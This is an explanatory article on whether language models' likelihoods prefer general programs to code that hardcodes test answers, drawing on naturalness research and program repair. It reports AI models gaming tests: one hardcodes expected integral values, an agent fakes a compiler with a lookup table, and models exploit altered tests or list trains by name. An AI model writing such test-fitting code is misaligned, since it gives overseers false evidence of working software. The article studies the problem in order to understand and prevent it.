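# Language-model likelihood as a preference for general code over programs fitted to their tests

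## What is a test-fitting program, and why might a language model find it improbable?

Programmers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with known correct answers. A *general program* computes the intended rule for all valid inputs. A *test-fitting program* passes by encoding the particular inputs or outputs of the tests, and it fails on other inputs. Developers increasingly use language models to write code, and they often train these models by rewarding code that passes tests, so general and test-fitting programs earn the same reward. One hope is that a model that has learned from human code will give test-fitting programs a low probability to begin with, and so will seldom write them.

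A program that should return the square of a whole number might have three tests, which require 4 for the input 2, 9 for 3, and 25 for 5. Both of these Python programs pass.

```python
def square(n):
    return n * n
```

```python
def square(n):
    if n == 2:
        return 4
    if n == 3:
        return 9
    if n == 5:
        return 25
```

Given the input 4, the general program returns 16 and the test-fitting program returns nothing. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) use a two-test version of this example in *Automatic Programming*. They start with a buggy program that adds the input to itself, which gives the right answer for 2 but not for 3. A poor repair tool "fixes" it by branching on the two tested inputs. They point out that such a repair is always possible, because one can write a branch for every example.

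Real systems produce programs like this. Anthropic printed one in the 2025 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its Claude 4 models. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was asked to write a function that computes integrals numerically. The evaluators had deliberately set the expected value in the fourth test to 0.152621, although the true integral is about 0.8427. The model wrote a correct routine, failed the fourth test, and then added a branch for each of the four tested functions that returned the expected number as a *literal*, a constant written directly in the code.

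*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example. A coding agent asked to build a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the results in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the tests the evaluators had held back.

Many incorrect programs pass their tests without being test-fitting. Deliberate exploits like the table were rare in *SpecBench*. Far more often, an agent built parts that worked separately but failed together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. That database was badly designed, but nothing in it encoded a test.

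Conversely, some lists of answers are good engineering. A function that returns the number of days in a month has to list them somewhere, recursive functions need base cases, and programmers precompute tables to save time. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting code that games its tests, instructs its automated judge to count hardcoded outputs for known test inputs as cheating, but says that returning precomputed answers for recognised input patterns "may be valid optimization". The code alone may not show which case applies. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends the more direct check of slightly altering a special-cased input and running the program again. The second `square` would fail this check, while a table of month lengths would pass.

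### Why more tests do not settle the matter

A program is *consistent* if it gives the right output on every example or test shown. For the squaring task there are infinitely many consistent programs, and it is easy to write down a whole family of them:

```python
def square(n):
    return n * n + k * (n - 2) * (n - 3) * (n - 5)
```

For any whole number `k`, the added term is zero at 2, 3 and 5, so the program passes, but at 4 it returns 16 − 2k. A fourth test at 4 would eliminate every program in this family except the one with k = 0, but multiplying the added term by `(n - 4)` produces a new infinite family that passes all four tests. Chan and Cotterell (2026) observe in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that, for any finite set of examples, infinitely many programs agree on the examples and differ elsewhere.

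The problem gets worse as the programming language becomes more expressive. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied tools that search for a program within a grammar, a fixed set of rules for which expressions are allowed. The tool proposes a program that fits the examples so far. If the program is wrong, a checker returns a counterexample, which the tool adds to its examples before trying again. They proved that for any number *m*, there is a grammar expressive enough that every such tool needs more than *m* examples to solve some problem. They also ran one tool on 180 problems with six grammars. On one of these problems, it needed 19 rounds with a grammar of simple comparisons and 88 with full integer arithmetic.

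In that experiment, the richer grammar also gave the tool more programs to search through, which could itself slow it down. Where the tool did slow down, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of cases, which suggests the larger search was the cause, and rose in 27%, which suggests the tool was finding wrong programs that fitted the examples. Overfitting therefore accounted for a substantial minority of the slowdown. Python is at the most expressive end of this scale, since it can express any branch and any table.

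Something other than the tests has to select among the programs that pass them. Forbidding branches and literals would exclude many good programs. Brevity is at best a rough criterion. Lyu and colleagues note that a limit on code size pushes a search towards code that generalises, but the table in *SpecBench* was shorter than the genuine compiler that the same run had produced earlier, which took 7,900 lines and passed only 53% of the visible tests.

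### Likelihood and naturalness

A language model offers another candidate. It reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, symbols or fragments of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token given everything before it. The *likelihood* of a program is the product of these probabilities over the program's text, including the final marker that ends it:

p(program) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(end | all tokens)

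Every factor also depends on the prompt, so the same program can have one likelihood after a description of the task and another after a list of tests.

Because products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, researchers use the *log-probability*, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives the *mean log-probability*. The two measures can rank programs differently. Suppose one program has 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has 20 tokens with probability 0.7 each. The shorter program has the higher likelihood (about 0.00098 against 0.00080), but the longer one has the higher mean log-probability because each of its tokens is easier to predict. A claim that a model "prefers" a program is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

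*Naturalness* is how predictable code is to a language model trained on human code. Studies usually report it as cross-entropy, which *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) computes by aggregating the logs of the token probabilities. Unusual code has high cross-entropy. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) cites measurements in which code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

The usual explanation starts from the view that programming is a form of human communication, which Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) take in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*. Developers like to write and read conventional, idiomatic code because it is easier to understand and maintain, and this habit leaves statistical patterns that a model can learn. The survey credits Hindle and colleagues with the first evidence that models built for natural language work well on code. *On the "Naturalness"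 of Buggy Code* (2015) makes a related suggestion, that code which is improbable to a good model is "possibly suspicious".

However, naturalness is always relative to a body of code. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, presents a tool that scores names and formatting by their log-probability under a model of the user's chosen codebase. A high score means a snippet resembles that codebase, whatever its quality. By the same reasoning, a model trained on a corpus full of test-fitting programs would give them high likelihood.

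### Bayes' rule for programs that pass

A *prior* is the preference among programs held before the tests are seen. If the tests contain no errors, Bayes' rule tells us how to combine the two. Write p₀(f) for the prior probability of a program f, and D for the tests:

p(f | D) = p₀(f) / (sum of p₀(g) over all programs g that pass D), if f passes D

p(f | D) = 0, if f fails any test in D

Conditioning on the tests removes every program that fails one and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior gives 0.02 to the general `square`, 0.0001 to the version with three branches, and 0.0019 to all other programs that pass the tests combined. These add up to 0.022, so after the tests the general program has probability 0.02/0.022, or about 91%, and the test-fitting one has about 0.5%. The ratio between them is 200 to 1 both before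 and after the tests. Passing the same tests cannot change the ratio between two programs' probabilities, so any preference between them comes from the prior.

This form of Bayes' rule assumes that the tests contain no errors, so it rules out any program that fails one. In Anthropic's integral task, the fourth expected value was wrong, so the correct program failed and would get probability zero, however high its prior. A preference for general code can therefore help only when some general program passes all the tests.

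Using a prior to choose between programs is an older idea than large language models. *Textual Features for Programming by Example* (2012) scores programs with a probabilistic grammar, which gives each rule for building an expression a probability, and tries the most probable programs first until one reproduces the user's example. Chan and Cotterell replace the grammar with a language model. They point out that this adds a complication, because a language model assigns probability to texts, and many texts compute the same function. `n * n`, `n ** 2` and `pow(n, 2)` all square a number, and a chain of branches can be written in any order or as a dictionary. The prior weight of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that produce it, which is much harder to measure than the likelihood of one text.

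### Where training comes in

A model acquires its likelihoods in *pretraining*, when developers train it to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, including human code. Further training changes these likelihoods. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model produces an answer and an automatic check, the *verifier*, determines the reward. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as typical verifiers. For the squaring task, the verifier would be the three tests, and the model would receive a reward of 1 if its program passes and 0 otherwise.

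A common algorithm for such training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores. Suppose a group contains the general program, the test-fitting program, the buggy `n + n`, and a program that crashes. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so their scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The general and test-fitting programs receive the same score. If all four programs had passed, all four scores would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards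 for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains.

Developers can add a term to the reward that keeps the model near its starting point. The *reference model* is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from this copy. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours answers to which the reference model gives low probability. The *KL penalty* subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies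 the reference probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, as the formula in *Beyond Normalization* (2026) implies. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to RLVR and that many training recipes for reasoning models omit them entirely.

### The hypothesis and its three parts

The hypothesis is that pretraining on human code gives general programs more prior weight than test-fitting ones. A person who needs squares writes `n * n`, and hardly anyone has a reason to write a function that squares only 2, 3 and 5. A test-fitting program must also contain each tested value as a literal, and literals that follow no visible pattern are hard to predict. But human code does contain tables and special cases, and a prompt that shows the tests lets the model copy the literals it needs. Whether a given model prefers general programs on a given prompt therefore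 has to be measured.

Even if this preference exists, it might be a poor guide to correctness. A version of `square` that returns 0 for negative inputs and `n * n` otherwise passes the three tests and looks like the kind of guard that programmers write every day, but it is wrong for −3. A model could rank the chain of branches far below both this program and the correct one, while its likelihoods give no useful indication of which of the two is right. Evidence that a model avoids test-fitting programs therefore does not establish that it can identify correct ones.

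A pretrained model's preference for general code may not survive training. The model might give the general `square` 200 times the probability of the test-fitting one, but RLVR would still reward both equally whenever the model sampled them. The KL penalty is the only part of the training objective that depends on the reference model's ranking. If its coefficient β is zero, the old preference can persist only through the model's starting weights and the answers it samples during training.

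## When does a list of special cases get a lower probability than a general rule?

The negative logarithm of a program's likelihood is the sum of the negative logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats (using natural logarithms) or one bit (using base 2). Each extra nat divides the program's probability by about 2.7. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this sum is also the length of a message, because arithmetic coding, a compression method, can use the model's predictions to store the text in about that many bits, for a given model and prompt. A less probable program therefore takes a longer message to specify.

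*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Its benchmark tests whether models can find the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. One sequence of 74 numbers starts with 22 that follow no pattern and continues with 22 that rise in steps of 3. In a small programming language designed for the benchmark, the line that writes out the patternless numbers takes 181 bits, while the line that generates the regular ones takes 24. These bit counts come from a fixed formula, not a trained model. A few bits select the function and the rest specify its arguments. Each number between 0 and 255 takes 8 bits, so the literals account for 176 of the 181. The generating line would stay at 24 bits for a longer run, while a list grows by 8 bits with every number.

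### Counting the cost

The same accounting works for Python. Suppose the general program and the list of special cases start with the same function header, which cancels out of the comparison. Let G be the cost of the rest of the general program. The list has a fixed cost A, which covers starting a list where the reader would expect a calculation and ending it after the last case. Each test then adds a branch, with a cost b for its wording (`if n ==` and `return`) and costs c₁ and c₂ for the input and output literals. For n tests:

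cost of the general program = G

cost of the list = A + n(b + c₁ + c₂)

p(general) / p(list) = exp(A + n(b + c₁ + c₂) − G)

The two costs are equal when

n* = (G − A) / (b + c₁ + c₂)

With fewer than n* tests the list is more probable, and with more than n* the general program is.

In an invented example, a general program has 8 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5 nats, for a total of −12. A list of special cases covers three tests in 30 tokens with an average of −0.6, for a total of −18. The general program is therefore e⁶, or about 403, times more probable. The list's total might consist of a fixed −3 plus −5 per test, with −1 for the wording of the branch and −2 for each of its two literals. With one test, the list would total −8 and be more probable than the general program. With two tests, it would total −13 and be less probable, and each further test would multiply the general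 program's advantage by e⁵, or about 148.

The formula depends heavily on the surprisal (negative log-probability) of literals, and there is some evidence that it can be high. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) lists rare literals among the tokens that may have high surprisal without being hard for people to understand. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) built a model of how readable people find code. They calculated each literal's surprisal per byte and averaged the highest fifth of these values. They kept this average as one of 11 features from a larger pool because an odd constant can go unnoticed in otherwise predictable code. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* (2019) predicted that the contents of strings would be much less repetitive than the code around them. None of these papers gives a standard surprisal for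 a literal, because it depends on what comes before.

Yoran and colleagues' example shows how large that dependence is. They also had a language model predict the 74 numbers directly. The first number took 11.8 bits. The number 173, which continues the steps of 3, took 2.0 bits, and the next number, which breaks the pattern, took 11.0. The sequence ends by repeating seven numbers from its beginning. By the last of these, the model could copy, and the literal took only 0.04 bits.

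### What makes the list cheaper

A prompt that shows the tests allows the same kind of copying. If it contains the line `assert square(5) == 25`, the model has just read every literal it needs for a branch that handles 5. Suppose each literal in the invented example adds 0.1 nats instead of 2. Each test then adds 1.2 nats, the crossing point moves from 1.8 tests to 7.5, and the list for three tests totals 6.6 nats. The list is now about 221 times more probable than the general program, which was previously 403 times more probable than the list.

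This calculation keeps G fixed, which is often unrealistic because prompts usually describe the task as well as giving tests. A description such as "return the square of a number" makes `n * n` very likely. If the description reduces G from 12 nats to 2, and starting a list alone adds more than 2 nats, the general program is more probable than the list for any number of tests. A prompt shifts the comparison toward the general program if it lowers G by more than it lowers the list's negative log-probability.

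Repetition also makes the wording of later branches more probable. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, show the model CodeLlama writing one `elif` branch after another. Although the conditions and statements differ each time, both the probability of the opening `elif` and the average probability of the tokens in the branch tend to rise as the repetitions accumulate. Dong and colleagues argue that the opposite is true of human code, where long runs of similar branches are rarer than short ones. One possible cause of the models' repetition, according to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), is that training corpora often contain a lot of repetitive text. The paper also describes repetition as a fallback for models when they are uncertain about the next token.

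If the negative log-probability that each new branch adds shrinks but levels off above zero, the list still becomes less probable than the general program, but only after more tests. If it falls towards zero quickly enough, the list may never become less probable. Suppose the list starts with a fixed 3 nats, its first branch adds 4, and each later branch adds half as much as the one before. The branches together never add more than 8 nats, so the list's total stays below the general program's 12 however many tests there are. This can only happen if the literals become more predictable as well as the wording. Each unrelated value that the model has not seen adds to the total, however routine the branch around it is.

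Repetition can also lower the probability of a list of special cases, because a model that gives a high probability to another branch gives a low probability to the end marker. Dong and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B on three sets of prompts built or selected to trigger repetition. When the model always took the most probable next token, it never ended its output within the length limit. The reduction is probably smaller for a list of test answers, because a prompt with exactly three tests gives the model a natural place to stop.

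G can grow without limit as the task gets harder. The rule for squaring fits on one line, but a scheduling algorithm or a compiler may need hundreds of steps, and the model can assign a low probability to every correct version. The list's probability, however, depends only on the tests. When G is very large, one would expect results like the lookup table that Zhao and colleagues found in place of a C compiler.

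Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar pattern in a logic task. They gave models facts about trains and asked for a rule that picks out the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. Together, the models gave 40 such answers in the 10 easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the 10 harder ones. The formula predicts this if rules become less probable as difficulty increases while names remain easy to copy. However, all of these answers came from models trained with RLVR. The other models produced none on the same tasks, so difficulty alone was not enough to make them write lists.

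Finally, human code contains many lists of special cases, so the fixed penalty A varies with the context. It should be high after `def square(n):` and low after `def days_in_month(m):`, or in a file of test fixtures, where functions that return fixed values are normal. Wang and Barr's opening example is a well-known function that calculates the day of the week from a table of month offsets hidden in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible readability score. A model that has seen the snippet many times might still assign it a high probability.

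*Instruction and Solution Probabilities as Heuristics for Inductive Programming* (2025) found that human code scores well above random code of the same size on a simple measure of probability, and that the gap widens as programs get longer. This supports the idea that probability can separate plausible programs from the many possible ones. But a list of special cases is probably harder to distinguish from ordinary human code than random code is, because a chain of branches uses the same keywords in the same order as much of that code.

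The table below applies the formula to several invented cases, with the fixed cost A at 3 nats throughout.

| Situation | Cost of general program (nats) | Cost per test (nats) | List is more probable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy rule, tests not in prompt | 12 | 5 | 1 test |
| Easy rule, literals copied from prompt | 12 | 1.2 | up to 7 tests |
| Easy rule, copied literals and predictable branches | 12 | 0.4 | up to 22 tests |
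| Easy rule that the prompt describes clearly | 2 | any | no number of tests |
| Hard algorithm, tests not in prompt | 150 | 5 | up to 29 tests |
| Hard algorithm, copied literals and predictable branches | 150 | 0.4 | up to 367 tests |

The numbers are invented because no published study appears to have measured the real ones. Such a study would compute the likelihood of a general and a hardcoded solution to the same problem under the same model, with and without the tests in the prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) nearly had the materials for this in *Inoculation Prompting*. For problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, they built functions that return exactly the output the first test requires, and they also trained models on correct solutions. They report how often models wrote each kind of program but not the probabilities the models assigned to the two texts.

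### Total and mean log-probability

In the example with 8 and 30 tokens, the general program has the higher total log-probability, by 6 nats, but the list has the higher mean per token, at −0.6 against −1.5. The two measures diverge further as the list gets longer. Adding a fourth branch of nine tokens with a total log-probability of −5 nats would make the list 148 times less probable, yet would raise its mean slightly, from −0.60 to −0.59. An extra branch doesn't lower the mean as long as its tokens are, on average, at least as predictable as those already in the list.

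Researchers use the mean because the total typically favours shorter programs, as *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) notes when defining both measures for choosing among sampled programs. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the same warning about multiple-choice answers. But *From Words to Code* (2023) warns that several predictable tokens can raise a long candidate's mean, and a chain of similar branches fits that description well. The mean also puts short programs at a further disadvantage, because almost every token in a one-line function is early, and early tokens often get low probabilities because they have little context, as *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* points out.

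*Lessons from the Trenches* also describes a correction that subtracts an answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with it, to reward answers that the question makes more likely. When the question includes tests, this could reward code for copying values from them. A literal whose negative log-probability is 2 nats without the question and 0.1 with it adds 1.9 to the score, so the six literals in a list of special cases for three tests add 11.4. A general program contains few test values, so it gains little or nothing this way.

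The total likelihood of a test-fitting program predicts how often a model will produce it, because a model that samples from its own distribution without adjustments writes each text with a frequency equal to that text's total likelihood. The mean per token describes how surprising a typical token is. A long program can be very unlikely to appear even if each of its tokens is easy to predict.

### One text and one function

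Even the total is the probability of a single text, and many texts can compute the same function, so the function's probability is split among them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) calls this program aliasing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described the same problem for ordinary language in *Surface Form Competition*: "computer" and "PC" split the probability, although either may be a correct answer. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) counted arithmetic programs and found that the number of valid texts grows exponentially, far faster than the number of distinct functions they compute.

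In symbols, the probability of a function f is:

P(f) = sum of p(x) over every text x that computes f

Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that compute the same function can reverse a comparison between two individual texts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to each of 20 texts that compute the squaring function, and 0.004 to the only text that computes a certain test-fitting function. The test-fitting text is the most probable single text, but the squaring function has a total probability of 0.02, five times that of the test-fitting function.

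*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) relies on this effect. It argues that a correct algorithm can be written in many ways, so correct programs pool their probability in one class, while errors are essentially random and scatter over many small classes. This argument applies poorly to test-fitting programs. They all copy from the same tests, so their errors are far from random, and many of them do the same thing on other inputs, such as returning nothing. They can also be written in many ways. Ten branches have about 3.6 million possible orders, which would add 15 nats to their combined log-probability if the model gave every order the same probability. But a model that copies tests from a prompt is likely to keep their order, in which case the other orders add little.

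Test-fitting programs can also differ from one another on untested inputs. One might return nothing, another 0, and another might raise an error. These are different functions, so each has its own P(f), but the rate of test-fitting depends on their total probability. If ten such functions had probability 0.004 each, for a total of 0.04, and the squaring function had probability 0.02, the model would write a test-fitting program twice as often as a squaring program, even though the squaring function would be more probable than any one of the ten.

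No general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function, so researchers estimate these sums by sampling programs and grouping those that behave alike. The grouping depends on which inputs they use to compare the programs. If they use only the visible tests, the general program and the chain of branches fall into the same group. Chan and Cotterell compare programs on a separate random sample of inputs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which analyses what the code does for inputs in general rather than for a few chosen values.

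### How prompts and reasoning change the prior

A program's likelihood depends on the prompt, so a model has a different prior for each prompt. The word "prior" is a little misleading when the prompt includes the tests. Chan and Cotterell, for example, define their prior as the model's distribution over programs given a prompt that already shows the initial examples. Putting examples in the prompt can change the relative probabilities of the programs that pass them, whereas using the examples as a filter only removes the programs that fail.

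Instructions can also change these probabilities. Wichers and colleagues showed models one test per problem, so a program could fit the test with a single `return` of a value already in the prompt. They tried four additions to the prompt that invited hardcoding, including an example of a hardcoded solution. None elicited hardcoding from Qwen 2 7B, a pretrained model, before they trained it further. They attribute this to the model not having learned to follow instructions. But the result also suggests that the model gave a low probability to starting even a very short list of special cases, or that the task descriptions made the correct programs likely.

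*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a Gemma model, before the study's additional training, hardcoded answers to MBPP problems almost every time the prompt asked it to. A preference for general code under a neutral prompt may therefore disappear when the prompt asks for hardcoding.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how much the wording of a prompt affects how often models exploit tests. The researchers altered tests to contradict the task description, so any program that passes them violates the description. On one set of problems, GPT-5 passed such tests 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. In a separate experiment on larger software tasks, hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero. This is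 consistent with models copying answers from the tests, but hiding the tests also prevents models from editing the test file, which was another common exploit. These rates are not a direct comparison between general and test-fitting programs, because no general program could pass the altered tests and the models could only exploit the tests or fail them.

Many current models write out reasoning before they write code. The probability of a program is then an average over everything the model might have written first:

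p(program | prompt) = sum over reasoning r of p(r | prompt) × p(program | prompt, r)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's reasoning leads to the general rule 30% of the time and to a plan to special-case the tests 1% of the time. In either case, the model then writes the corresponding program with probability 0.5. The general program has probability 0.15 and the list of special cases 0.005, a ratio of 30 to 1. Someone who measured only the probability of the code given the reasoning before it would get 0.5 for both programs and conclude that the model had no preference.

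Reasoning can make the general program much more likely when the rule is hard, because it breaks one improbable step into many smaller ones. It can also give a model more chances to notice that a list would pass the tests. When Helff and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini from low to medium to high, the number of answers that listed trains instead of stating a rule rose from 0 to 32 to 84.

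Summing a program's probability over all possible reasoning is impractical, so researchers approximate it. Chan and Cotterell let their models reason before writing a program, but then compute the probability of the code block directly after the prompt, without the reasoning. They compared this shortcut with the exact probabilities of the sampled outputs, and the two performed about equally well as weights in their method. However, the shortcut does not measure the probability that the model will write the program when it reasons first.

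## Is improbable code more often wrong code?

We lack direct measurements comparing the likelihood of general programs with that of programs fitted to their tests, but researchers have measured the likelihood of ordinary bugs for more than a decade. Their results show how closely likelihood tracks correctness more broadly. Research on automatic repair is the most relevant, because it compares correct and incorrect programs that pass the same tests.

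This research starts from *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle et al., 2012), which showed that simple statistical models predict code well because it is so repetitive. Rigid syntax is probably only part of the explanation. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted keywords, operators and delimiters from code, and the corresponding function words from English. The gap in predictability between code and English grew from 2–5 bits to 4–8 bits. (Another team reported that the gap shrinks, but they compared both versions of the code with a single version of English.) Much of the regularity therefore seems to come from programmers' habits, so a line that breaks a habit might be a mistake.

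### Buggy lines and their fixes

*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* tested this idea on ten open-source Java projects. The researchers searched the messages of 38,003 commits, or saved changes, for words such as "bug" and "fix", and found 8,296 that repaired bugs. They treated the lines that a repair deleted as buggy and the lines it added as fixed. Their model, much simpler than a modern one, estimated each token's probability from counts of short token sequences in the rest of the project and in the same file. A line's entropy was the average surprisal of its tokens, in bits.

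Buggy lines had higher entropy than other lines, and the difference was largest for small repairs. When a repair deleted at most two lines from a file, the buggy lines averaged 1.67 to 1.80 bits more than the others. When the researchers included repairs of up to 30 deleted lines, the difference fell to between 0.80 and 0.84 bits, perhaps because large repairs also delete correct lines. Fixing a bug lowered the entropy by 1.52 to 1.62 bits for the smallest repairs and by 0.53 to 0.58 bits for the full set.

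In the networking library Netty, a programmer called `setSuccess` where the same file had already used `trySuccess` three times. The unusual call made the buggy line improbable, and correcting it lowered the line's entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34. In another case, the correction raised the entropy by 5.75 bits. A programmer had copied a statement about `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the variable to `maxHeaderSize`, so the bug had low entropy because the same statement already existed elsewhere in the code.

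Buggy and normal lines overlapped a lot in how surprising they were. The standardised difference, which is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.56 for the smallest repairs and 0.26 for the full set. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random buggy line is more surprising than a random normal line about 65% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second. Bugs are also rare. The data contained about 660 unchanged lines for every buggy one, so even if a ranking doubled a reviewer's chance of hitting a buggy line, the reviewer would still read hundreds of sound lines for each bug.

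Researchers scored how quickly a reviewer who could read only 5% of the code would reach the bugs. Reading the highest-entropy lines first beat random order by only 17%. The score rose to more than twice that of random order when they compared each line only with lines of the same syntactic type and gave more weight to types that had often contained bugs. That weighting uses the record of past bugs, so entropy does not account for the whole gain. The adjusted ranking performed about as well as PMD and FindBugs, two common tools that search code for known patterns of error. Ordering each tool's warnings by entropy worked better than using the tool alone.

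Later studies mostly found an effect in the same direction, but better models did not improve the results dramatically. Lanchantin and Gao (2018), in *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the test on one of the ten projects with a neural network that read code character by character. The average entropy was 1.65 for buggy lines and 1.59 for others, and the network separated the two groups slightly better than the older kind of model. This entropy measures how uncertain the network was about the next character, not how improbable the actual character was, which may partly explain why the gap was so small.

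*CodeBERT-nt* used a Microsoft model pretrained on code from more than six million projects. The researchers hid pieces of code one at a time and checked how well the model restored them. They started from 2,510 buggy versions of 40 Java projects, where people had manually separated each bug fix from unrelated changes. Checking the lines the model restored worst first found bugs sooner than checking lines in random order or longest first, so line length alone doesn't fully explain the result. But the model was only slightly better than simple models built from each project's own code.

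All of these scores are averages per token, so they do not show that a model would write the fix more often than the bug. The repairs in the ten Java projects replaced 88,058 lines with 204,242, and the extra length lowers their total likelihood.

### Correct code that a model finds improbable

A program can also be improbable without being wrong. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* measured this by rewriting expressions from Java and Python projects without changing what they compute. The rewrites swapped the two sides of an addition or a comparison, added or removed unnecessary parentheses, or exchanged variable names. A model trained on other projects then scored both versions.

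The programmer's original code was usually more probable than the altered version. When arithmetic operands in Java were swapped, such as changing `length + 10` to `10 + length`, the basic model made the original 1.68 times as probable per token. A model that also used the surrounding file made it 8 times as probable, a difference of 3 bits. Swapping the sides of a comparison lowered the log-probability by about 1.2 bits. Removing unnecessary parentheses did not significantly change the probability under the basic model.

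The researchers then asked 60 people who had passed a short Java test to choose between versions. Their choices matched the model's 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most participants made the same choice as the model on 80% of the comparison swaps and 65% of the arithmetic swaps, but on only half of the pairs with added parentheses. When the model favoured the original, the fitted odds that a person did too were 3.7 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 when it favoured the rewritten version. These pairs were among those with the largest changes in probability, so agreement on ordinary pairs may well be lower.

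Likelihood therefore partly reflects what programmers like to read, but the two versions in each pair were equally correct. A harmless swap changed the score by 1 to 3 bits per token, while repairing a small bug changed it by about 1.5. The comparison is rough because the two studies averaged over different stretches of code, but it suggests that a difference of this size between two programs may reflect only style.

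Larger differences in probability don't necessarily indicate errors either. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) compared programming languages by perplexity, a measure of a model's average surprise per token. All 18 models in the study gave Shell scripts the highest perplexity, but this isn't evidence that Shell scripts are the most likely to be wrong. One false alarm in the report on the ten Java projects was a correct line that introduced a logging statement. It scored as improbable because nothing like it had appeared in the project before.

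### Patches that pass the tests

Researchers in *automatic program repair* check whether buggy code passes the tests, which nobody did in the studies so far. A repair tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. The tool estimates where the fault is, generates many candidate changes, or *patches*, and runs the tests on each. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes every test and *correct* if it also repairs the fault as the developer intended. A plausible but incorrect patch is *overfitted*. Overfitted patches include test-fitting ones that branch on a tested input, and others that change a condition or a call in a way the tests do not catch.

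Overfitting is common. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Kolak and colleagues, 2024) used 1,290 plausible patches, meaning ones that pass the tests, for 197 bugs, and 1,093 of the patches were wrong. The bugs came from Defects4J, a standard benchmark of real faults in Java projects. One bug was in a charting library that failed to check whether an object existed before using it. The repair tool TBar, which fills in human-written templates for common repairs, tried to fix it. Its 19th attempt stopped the crash and passed all the tests, but did not do what the developer's fix did. The correct patch came much later in TBar's order.

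A language model can help in two ways. It can put candidates in order before the tool runs the tests, which saves time, or it can choose among the candidates that have passed, which is the case that matters for the hypothesis. The simplest method is to prefer the patch with the highest likelihood. Yang and colleagues instead used the change in entropy that a patch causes:

entropy-delta = entropy of the original code − entropy of the patched code

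A positive value means the patch made the code more predictable. If two patches replace the same lines, the first term is the same for both, so entropy-delta ranks them as the entropy of the new code would. The two rankings differ only when patches alter different places, where entropy-delta favours those that replace surprising code. For the charting bug, the correct patch scored 0.25, the overfitted one −1.18, and one that failed the tests −0.39. The ranking therefore put the correct patch first, but it put the failing patch above the overfitted one, which had passed the tests.

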